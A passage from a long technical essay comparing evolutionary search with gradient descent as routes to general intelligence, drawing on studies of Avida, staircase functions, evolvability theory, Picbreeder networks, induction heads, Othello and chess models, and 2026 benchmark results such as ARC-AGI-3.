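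The usual rescaling of scores may be a simpler explanation for some failures. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that without it, even two copies could improve several models. With two copies, rescaling turns any difference in their scores into +1 and −1, so one extra correct answer gained by luck has as much influence as a large improvement. They limit their conclusion to models that are already capable, and don't claim that two copies are always enough.

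The Sudoku result shows another difference between the evolution strategy and natural selection. The evolution strategy makes progress even when every altered copy is worse than its parent, whereas a rule that keeps only improvements would reject all of those copies.

### How much cheaper the search has to be

For the largest training runs of 2026 to be able to reach general intelligence, the search would have to take about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's total. Gradients have a two-billion-fold advantage for a model with seven billion weights. Even if the search got that full advantage, about nine orders of magnitude, it would still need about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, more than 30,000 times the estimate for the largest runs.

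But this calculation isn't valid. Evolution searched over genomes, which are far smaller than a description of the brain's wiring. Most of the 10^41 FLOP comes from animals using their brains, including to learn, so it is not a count of mutations that gradient descent could replace. The fine-tuning experiments also show that a search can be much easier than the number of weights would suggest. If relatively few genetic changes mattered for intelligence, natural selection may have been less wasteful than a comparison based on weights implies, and gradients would save less.

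By these estimates, no computer that people are likely to build soon could straightforwardly replay evolution. Someone who expects gradient descent to succeed must therefore believe that it can search with far less computation than evolution used. Language models trained with about 10^27 FLOP already have a wide range of abilities, which is some evidence for this, although training on human writing spared them part of the search.

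## Which designs step-by-step search can reach

Extra computation does little to help a search that has no useful next step. Natural selection and gradient descent both build on partial successes, and experiments with evolving programs and with neural networks show that they do badly when there are none.

### Programs that evolved a logic function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied evolution in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs. Each program is a sequence of instructions from a set of 26, and copying errors replace, insert or delete instructions. The programs compete for processing time, and a program that performs a logic function on its input gets more of it, so it makes more copies of itself.

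The hardest of nine such functions, called EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction was NAND ("not both"), and a program must use it at least five times to compute EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write took 19 instructions. Harder functions earned programs more processing time, from twice as much for the simplest to 32 times as much for EQU.

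Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not compute any of the functions.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations also rewarded for simpler functions. Both are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the original length. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations of missing rewards, so no particular simpler function was necessary.

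In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU first appeared in a program of 60 instructions. Computing EQU required 35 of them, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs had the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared. Selection can't preserve such a mutation for later use, but the mutation can survive briefly by luck, and occasionally the right one follows immediately.

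A critic might say that the researchers made EQU too easy to evolve by rewarding the intermediate stages. The researchers reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved when those stages were not rewarded. That is a good answer for biology, but AI engineers still need to know whether a training task rewards the intermediate stages of the ability they want. Even with all the rewards, 27 of the 50 populations had not evolved EQU by the end of the experiment.

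### Learning a formula one term at a time

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in networks trained by gradient descent. Each network received 30 inputs, randomly set to +1 or −1, and had to learn a formula from examples. One formula was the product of ten of the inputs, and the other was a "staircase", the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to that same product. A five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly, starting with the short terms and finishing with the longest. With the same settings, it made no meaningful progress on the product alone.

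Three inputs are enough to see why. A term is useful to a learner if it correlates with the target, meaning that the average of the term times the target is not zero. For example, multiplying x₁ by x₁x₂x₃ gives x₂x₃, because x₁ times itself is always 1. Since x₂x₃ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, its average is zero. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| Term | Correlation with x₁x₂x₃ | Correlation with x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
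|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1 |

When the target is the product alone, every partial answer looks useless. With the staircase, x₁ helps immediately, and x₂ helps in combination with x₁ but not by itself.

The proof that Abbe and colleagues give uses neurons that add their weighted inputs and square the result. If a neuron receives signals u and v, each +1 or −1, with weights a and b, then

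(au + bv)² = a² + b² + 2ab·uv.

An adjustable constant can cancel a² + b², leaving 2ab times the product uv. Let t be the correlation of uv with the part of the target the network has not yet learned. The squared error is (2ab − t)² plus an amount this neuron can't change. The slope of the error with respect to b is 4a(2ab − t).

Suppose both weights start at 0.1. If t is 1, the slope is 0.4 × (0.02 − 1) = −0.392, so gradient descent increases b. If t is 0, the slope is +0.008, so gradient descent slowly shrinks b toward zero. The weight a behaves the same way.

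On the staircase, the first neuron can combine a constant input of 1 with x₁. Here t is 1, so the weights grow until the neuron outputs x₁. A second neuron combines that output with x₂ to make x₁x₂, and a third combines x₁x₂ with x₃ to make x₁x₂x₃. When the target is only x₁x₂x₃, t is 0 for the first two neurons, so their weights shrink and the third neuron never receives the x₁x₂ it needs.

In this calculation, the layers are trained one at a time. In ordinary training, later layers pass back a weak signal about partial products, so a network can still learn a product of a few inputs, but the difficulty grows quickly with the number of inputs. A learner that must guess three of 30 inputs at once has 4,060 combinations to try, while one that can find them one by one needs at most 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 tries. For ten of the 30 inputs, the figures are about 30 million and 255.

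Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can efficiently learn any sum of products in which each longer product extends a shorter one by a single input, as long as the sum does not have too many terms. The proof covers networks with random connections trained layer by layer, which is not how language models are usually trained, although their experiments used more standard networks. They also cite evidence that on many real data sets simple networks first fit a straight-line rule and then refine it, as one would expect if real tasks had something like this staircase structure.

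Gradient descent may fail to learn a target whose simplest parts are missing, even when another method would succeed. Suppose a target contains the product of all 30 inputs and a chain of successively shorter products, but the chain ends well before the short ones. A method designed for this structure can start from the full product and work down, testing which input to remove at each step. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent on an ordinary network can't learn such targets efficiently, because it has to start with the short products.

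### What the theory guarantees

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a mathematical model of what evolution can reach. In the model, a genome encodes a rule for responding to conditions, and its fitness is how well the rule agrees, on average, with an ideal rule. Each generation tries a limited number of mutations, scores them on a limited number of experiences, and keeps an improvement if there is one. A class of rules is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal in a number of generations that grows moderately with the size of the problem, for example as its square or cube, instead of doubling with each added input.

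Valiant showed that some simple classes of rules are evolvable, such as those of the form "respond if conditions 2, 5 and 7 all hold", when all combinations of conditions are equally common. A genome that checks only condition 2 does better than one that checks nothing, and each correct condition added after that improves it further.

Vitaly Feldman then proved, in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008, after an earlier version of Valiant's paper), that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a restricted kind of learner can learn. This learner can only propose rules and receive an approximate measure of how strongly each one correlates with the right rule, without ever seeing individual examples.

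Such a learner can't efficiently find an unknown product of inputs, a task known as parity because the answer depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible products. Every wrong one has a correlation of exactly zero with the right one, so a failed guess doesn't help the learner choose the next. A learner that can examine individual examples can find the product efficiently, because each example gives an equation about which inputs belong to it, and 30 independent equations are enough to solve for all of them.

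Gradient descent can resemble either kind of learner, depending on how engineers run it. Full-batch gradient descent averages the slopes over all the data before each step. With some noise in the calculation, it fails on long parities for the same reason that evolution does in Valiant's model. Stochastic gradient descent uses one or a few examples per step, so each step can carry information about a particular example. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that, with a suitable network, stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity.

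That result rules out a general claim that gradient descent is too weak to find intelligence. But the suitable network is contrived. Abbe and colleagues explain that its parts have different jobs and together imitate another learning algorithm. Someone has to build that algorithm into the wiring and starting weights, so training does not discover it. Feldman's proof has a similar limitation, because it relies on a system of mutations chosen to suit the learner that evolution has to imitate. Neither theorem shows what an ordinary network with random starting weights will learn in a practical amount of time.

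### When selection and gradient descent take the same steps

The keep-or-discard rule that Whitelam and colleagues analyzed takes steps of the same average size however steep the slope is. They also studied a rule that accepts harmful mutations with a probability that falls as the harm increases. With small mutations, average progress under this second rule is proportional to the slope, as in ordinary gradient descent, so it slows down where the loss is nearly flat. In simulations of both shallow and deep networks, the agreement with gradient descent held approximately for mutations of realistic size.

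Grimmer objects that these acceptance rules come from physics instead of biology, and derives gradient methods directly from selection in a population. The derivation requires several conditions:

- Organisms reproduce asexually, so offspring inherit the whole genome apart from mutations.
- Genomes consist of continuous numbers, like a network's weights.
- Mutations are random and do not favor helpful directions.
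- An organism's fitness does not depend on how common other types are.
- The group being tracked varies only a little.

Under these conditions the group's average genome moves up the fitness gradient, with random drift of a specific size added. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes another limit in which selection and mutation are both weak. Its equations for a changing population are related to gradient flows, but they track the distribution of the whole population rather than a single network.

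Most animals reproduce sexually, which violates at least the first condition. The programs in Avida reproduce asexually, but their genomes are made of separate instructions, and a single mutation can halve their fitness. The correspondence therefore does not explain why EQU and the ten-input product were both out of reach. The simpler reason is that neither search received any signal from partial success.

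A population can also cross some terrain where a single network would stop. Grimmer imagines a maze in which fitness is equal everywhere in the corridors, zero in the walls and higher beyond the exit. Gradient descent would not move inside a corridor, because the slope there is zero. A population spreads through random mutation, and selection removes whatever enters the walls, so eventually some members reach the exit. A genome in Grimmer's maze has only two numbers. With billions of weights, a population could spread in far more directions, so random spreading would find the exit much less reliably.

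*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats stochastic gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, but acknowledges the objection that the gradient biases its variation. That bias greatly reduces the searching needed, but only where the loss has a slope.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A search may produce the right behavior with a poor internal design. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent usually does this. They compared networks that draw the same picture but came from different kinds of search.

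The first kind came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the color of each point from its coordinates. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users had no set goal and followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

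Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then gave a copy of this layout random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures were practically identical. (On the original, unconverted layout, gradient descent failed to reproduce the picture, even though evolution had found weights that worked.)

Because the only inputs are coordinates, researchers can show what each neuron computes as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and carried through the later layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and the two sides of each picture did not match until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while doing so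 in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

The paper calls the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network has separate machinery for things that follow the same rule, such as the two sides of a face, and "entangled" means that changing one feature disturbs others. Such a network may perform well but be hard to improve, since a better way of drawing one eye will not carry over to the other. If large models have the same fault, training in small steps could give them good scores but make further learning difficult.

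The direct evidence is small in scale, mainly images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, each drawn by a tiny network. A network trained on one skull also has no evidence that skulls in general are symmetric, whereas Picbreeder's users could favor symmetry at every stage because they liked it. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it discovers the shared rule, but they did not run the experiment.

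Their evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. More data may have given GPT-4 a single procedure for adding, or may have filled the gaps while leaving several procedures in place. The paper predicts that the harm will be greatest at the frontier of knowledge, where data is scarce. Original research results from language models are therefore evidence against a severe version of the hypothesis, but not against the claim that a better-organized network would learn more easily.

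Gradient descent may also not be the main cause of the problem. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm finished pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the ones people had bred without a target. This suggests that aiming directly at a goal is part of the problem whichever search method one uses. Kumar and colleagues accept this and say that gradient descent might produce tidier networks if it were used to seek novelty.

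*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a later experiment that copied Picbreeder's conditions but replaced the human users with AI agents that can interpret images. The researchers also tried giving the agents different personalities. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the agents tended to return to the same ideas, but explored better when their personalities were more varied. The agents also evolved a skull that changed smoothly when the researchers altered its network and was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent. Live human judgment is therefore not essential, although the agents had learned from human pictures and text.

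### Tidier networks from gradient descent

Two studies from 2026 suggest that gradient descent can find better-organized networks if engineers change the conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of Picbreeder's networks, reset the adjustable weights and retrained them. Some neurons then developed symmetric patterns. They also repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its parts more regular.

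To score organization, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used an AI model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all three Picbreeder pictures, even though they left as many weights as the new method. The new method did better, but only near a certain number of layers, which differed by picture. Do and colleagues also got organized networks for pictures from outside Picbreeder, with weaker results for natural scenes. An AI judge is an imperfect measure, but the comparison suggests that which connections a network has can matter more than how many it has.

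In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues changed the loss instead. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull study. They added a second network that compresses the first network's activity and then reconstructs it. The first network is trained to do its task while keeping the reconstruction error low. This favors regular patterns of activity, because they are easier to compress. The second network learns mainly from the parts it already reconstructs well, so that it does not adapt to the irregular parts.

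With this extra loss, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with more symmetric neurons from some random starts, but not all. These networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. An arithmetic experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems in a number system that wraps around at 97, and tested it on the other half. Such networks often memorize their training problems long before they can solve new ones. This delayed improvement is called "grokking".

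| Training method | Median steps to 99% accuracy on new problems | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and the extra loss | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| The extra loss only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

The table gives the version of the extra loss that worked fastest. It counts training steps but not the computation needed to run the second network, which is considerable for this version. Another version succeeded in only one of eight runs without weight decay. Even so, the experiment weakens the suggestion that good internal structure requires an open-ended search. But people helped gradient descent by adding a preference for regularity that the task itself did not reward.

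The way bodies grow may have given evolution a similar preference. A gene that affects limb growth can lengthen both legs at once, so a small genetic step often produces a coordinated change. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that machine learning has neglected this side of biology, and that adjusting a large unstructured network in small steps leaves it poorly organized and prone to overwriting old knowledge. They propose building principles of development into learning systems. The experiments with pruning and the extra loss suggest that less drastic changes may also help.

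### Which steps to reward

Judging by the experiments so far, engineers have some control over what a search can reach, because they choose the tasks. They do not have to reward every step, since the largest gap between rewarded steps matters more than the total number of steps. If a target is x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, a learner that has found x₁ must find x₂ and x₃ together, from 406 possible pairs of the remaining 29 inputs. If the target also included x₁x₂, the learner could find them one at a time in at most 57 tries, but 406 is still manageable. If the target instead jumps from x₁ to a product of x₁ and nine others, the learner must search about 10 million combinations.

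Engineers also don't have to know the exact path in advance. Avida's populations often evolved EQU by different routes when some of the usual rewards were missing, as long as enough other functions were rewarded. In Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and a user who had scored early pictures by their resemblance to a skull might have discarded the ones that led to it. Both cases fit Clune's proposal to train on a wide variety of challenges instead of rewarding only progress toward the goal.

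The order of the tasks could also affect the quality of the result. Kumar and colleagues point out that a language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. It may develop crude arithmetic just for calculus before it has a general method, then keep both. A school curriculum avoids this by teaching arithmetic first. But Kumar and colleagues doubt that anyone could put all human knowledge in the right order by hand. They ask, for example, whether toasters should come before ovens. Children partly solve the problem by ignoring what they are not ready to learn, and people can later notice that two ideas are the same and merge them.

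Training data can also supply steps that a task lacks. A network that sees only the final product of ten inputs gets no credit for a partial answer. If the data include every running product, each one depends only on the previous product and one more input, so the network only has to learn to multiply two signals and do so repeatedly. Text in which people show their working can have the same effect, because predicting each step is a much smaller problem than predicting the answer directly.

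## Which abilities trained networks have formed on their own

Text that shows every step of a calculation makes those steps easier to learn, but a network trained on it might still not form a given ability. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out which abilities they have formed. Good test scores are not enough, because a network can often get the right answers using rules of thumb, without planning or a model of the world.

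Researchers look inside the network for two kinds of evidence. The first comes from a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers also switch off part of the network or change some activations, and check whether the output changes as they expected.

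### Completing a pattern

Learning to learn has the best-understood mechanism of the candidate parts. Most layers of a transformer contain several attention heads. At each token, a head compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from each earlier token, and copies information from the tokens that match best.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions someone with the invented name "Zorp Tarn", and later "Zorp" appears again. If each word is one token, the pair works in two steps:

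1. A head in an early layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The token "Tarn" now carries a record that "Zorp" came before it.
2. At the second "Zorp", a head in a later layer searches for a token whose record matches "Zorp". It finds "Tarn" and makes "Tarn" a more likely prediction for the next token.

The second head is an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training, so it is not a table of memorized phrases. It is a simple version of the operations on variables that Marcus thought might have to be innate. Training produced the rule, although people built in the attention mechanism that does the matching.

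Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. At first the difference was below 0.15 nats, meaning the correct token typically got less than 1.2 times as much probability at the later position. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference jumped to about 0.4 nats, or 1.5 times as much probability, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models was 1 or 2 percent of the way through training.

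The change also made some predictions worse. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Models with only one layer never showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. The researchers then removed the need for that earlier head by changing the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key. Even one-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models started to do so earlier in training. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

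For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, and some other change in the same period could have caused both the induction heads and the improvement. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights had to predict artificial sequences. With their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. These models are still small by current standards, and predicting artificial sequences depends more on completing patterns than most real tasks do.

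The two heads probably formed abruptly because neither can complete a pattern without the other. This is a small version of the gap between rewarded steps that kept networks from learning a long product. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that only three directions in weight space accounted for how an induction head emerged, and that the time it took to form grew with the square of the input's length. Gradient descent can cross this gap, but the result suggests that mechanisms connecting distant parts of an input may take much longer to form.

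### Gradient descent inside a network

A transformer can also learn a numerical rule from its input. In the usual experiment, each input contains several pairs of numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as y = 2x, and ends with a new x. The network must predict the matching y. The rule changes from one input to the next, so the network can't store it in its weights.

One layer of attention is well suited to this task. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new x is 3. If gradient descent fits y = wx, starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.05, one step gives w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction is 3. A simplified attention head can get the same number without computing w. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x to measure how well they match, weights the earlier values of y by the results, adds them up, and scales the sum by 0.1: 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 ×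 4) = 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step is not enough, but further layers can perform further steps.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports strong evidence that transformers made only of attention layers learn to carry out gradient descent in context when they train on simple regression tasks, and that deeper ones use an accelerated version. Their ability to carry out gradient descent was not enough reason to expect this result. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer needs particular weights to carry out a particular algorithm, and training might never find them.

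Researchers disagree about which algorithm training finds. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that it is a second-order method, which takes account of how the slope itself changes. The two kinds of method differ in how fast they approach the answer. In the example, each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, whereas one well-known second-order method squares the fraction that remains:

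| Steps | w by gradient descent | w by a second-order method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Which side is right matters little for the argument from evolution, because both methods are learning algorithms that nobody wrote into the network. A more serious doubt is that these networks trained only on regression problems, so the loss directly rewarded a method for solving them. People had also varied the rule, which made stored answers useless, as in *AutoML-Zero*. A language model that picks up an invented code from a few examples may be doing something quite different.

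### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that networks form a model of the world comes from Othello, a game played on a board with 64 squares. A player who places a disc flips any lines of the opponent's discs that lie between it and another of the player's own. Knowing which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the color of every disc, and a single move can change the color of many discs.

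*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style model trained only on lists of Othello moves. It learned to produce legal moves without ever seeing a board or the rules, and the game has far too many possible positions to memorize. The researchers trained one probe per square to predict from the model's activations whether that square was black, white or empty. Two-layer probes did this with high accuracy, while linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, did poorly.

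The two-layer probes might still have been computing the board themselves from some simpler record of the moves. The researchers therefore edited the activations until they matched a different position, for example one in which a disc had changed color. In certain situations, the network then predicted the moves that were legal on the edited board, as expected if it uses its internal board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why linear probes had failed. Researchers had used them to look for black and white discs, as a person would describe the board, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose m is +1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for an opponent's disc, and t is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t is +1, and a linear probe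 computes a weighted sum, which can't represent that product. When the researchers trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead, the probes worked, and simple additions to the activations could control which moves the network predicted.

Later work has raised doubts about how much the network simulates the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on an Othello network with only one layer. One layer leaves little room for replaying a game move by move, so the board state that probes read may sometimes come from simpler regularities. The original network also appears to have several separate circuits for finding legal moves near the end of a game, which would fit the complaint that gradient descent produces fractured designs.

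*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. It compares the models' internal representations using tools developed for matching words across languages, and presents the results as more direct evidence for an internal board. But the representations could also be similar because the models all learned the same shortcuts. Even a perfect internal board would model only a tiny world with fixed rules, where predicting legal moves requires knowing almost everything about the position.

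### Looking ahead without a search program

In AlphaZero and MuZero, people wrote the tree search. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program of the same type, has a network that can also choose a move in a single pass, without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this network considers future moves, using tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without looking ahead.

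The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace the activations for one square and measure how much the network's choice of move changed. Squares that would matter only in later moves had an unusually large effect. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

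Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network seems to find the solution partway through its calculation but then chooses another move. It concludes that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override the look-ahead.

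Leela's network is also not a clear case of planning that formed on its own. Like AlphaZero's, it was trained partly to predict the choices of a hand-written planner, a tree search. The network found its own way to make those predictions.

Sokoban is a better test. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned Sokoban from rewards, with no search program and no built-in model of the game. They used probes to find plans in its activations, watched the plans form, and confirmed that changing a plan changed what the agent did. The plans appeared during training when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before acting. Its method closely resembled a search that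 works forward from the start and backward from the goal at once.

The agent's architecture still helped. It combines a memory with convolution, so it can keep information about each part of the board in place and update it repeatedly. This layout suits planning routes on a grid, though the designers gave the agent no concept of a route.

Language models plan too, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, it already had patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a line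 that led up to "green". The method relies on a simplified copy of the model, so it may miss part of what happens, but the interventions changed the original model's output.

Pretraining scores only the prediction of the next token, but it can reward planning without anyone having intended it. Poets choose their rhymes in advance, and the choice affects the words that come before the rhyme. A model that guesses the rhyme early will therefore predict those words better.

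### Units that divide the work

Some psychologists regard specialized brain regions, such as the one for recognizing faces, as inherited modules. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Katharina Dobs and colleagues tested whether training could produce similar specialization in a network that learned to recognize both faces and objects. They did not train the network to separate the two tasks, but switching off the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and switching off the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect.

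Induction heads are another case, since disabling them harms in-context learning far more than disabling other heads does. In the face experiment, however, Dobs and colleagues chose the two tasks and supplied labels for both, whereas an infant must get its training signals elsewhere. The likeness to the brain is also incomplete, because brain regions are groups of neighboring cells and the units in an ordinary network layer have no comparable arrangement.

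### Longer tasks and paid work

Nearly all of these experiments used small networks or narrow tasks, because researchers can rarely trace a mechanism through a frontier model. Most of the evidence on the largest models is about what they can do rather than how they do it.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, finds that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely about software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

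The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Professionals still did better on most projects, but such rapid improvement makes it unlikely that a missing component was keeping the systems at the 2025 level.

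The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude did much of the later work. The training data could not have contained such a proof, so the result rules out the view that language models only repeat what people have written. Mathematics is unusually favorable to this kind of search because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, which is more exact feedback than most freelance clients can give.

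### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, the system plays short games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and plan. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need.

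ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models of spring 2026 failed, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 percent. In 160 recorded games, one common problem was that a model understood the local effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. By this measure, models that could already write long programs were poor at forming a world model of an unfamiliar game.

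GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra took notes in its own compact notation to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When researchers also let it run code, it wrote planners and search programs for particular games, whereas AlphaZero used a tree search written by people. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened.

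The results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The table gives the best scores in percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for the two newer models.

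| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness, with 81.2 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because only the lower score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent under that harness.

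The adapter mostly gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts, which a human player always has, and contains no knowledge of the games. Other harnesses supply more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 95.4 percent without changing its weights, although the method also gave the model a second attempt at games where it had scored below 80 percent.

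In July a model needed people to give it a procedure for building a world model, while by September a newer model built symbolic models without that procedure. This fits the pattern Sutton described in chess and speech recognition. But OpenAI chose what Astra practiced on, so better-designed training may account for part of the change.

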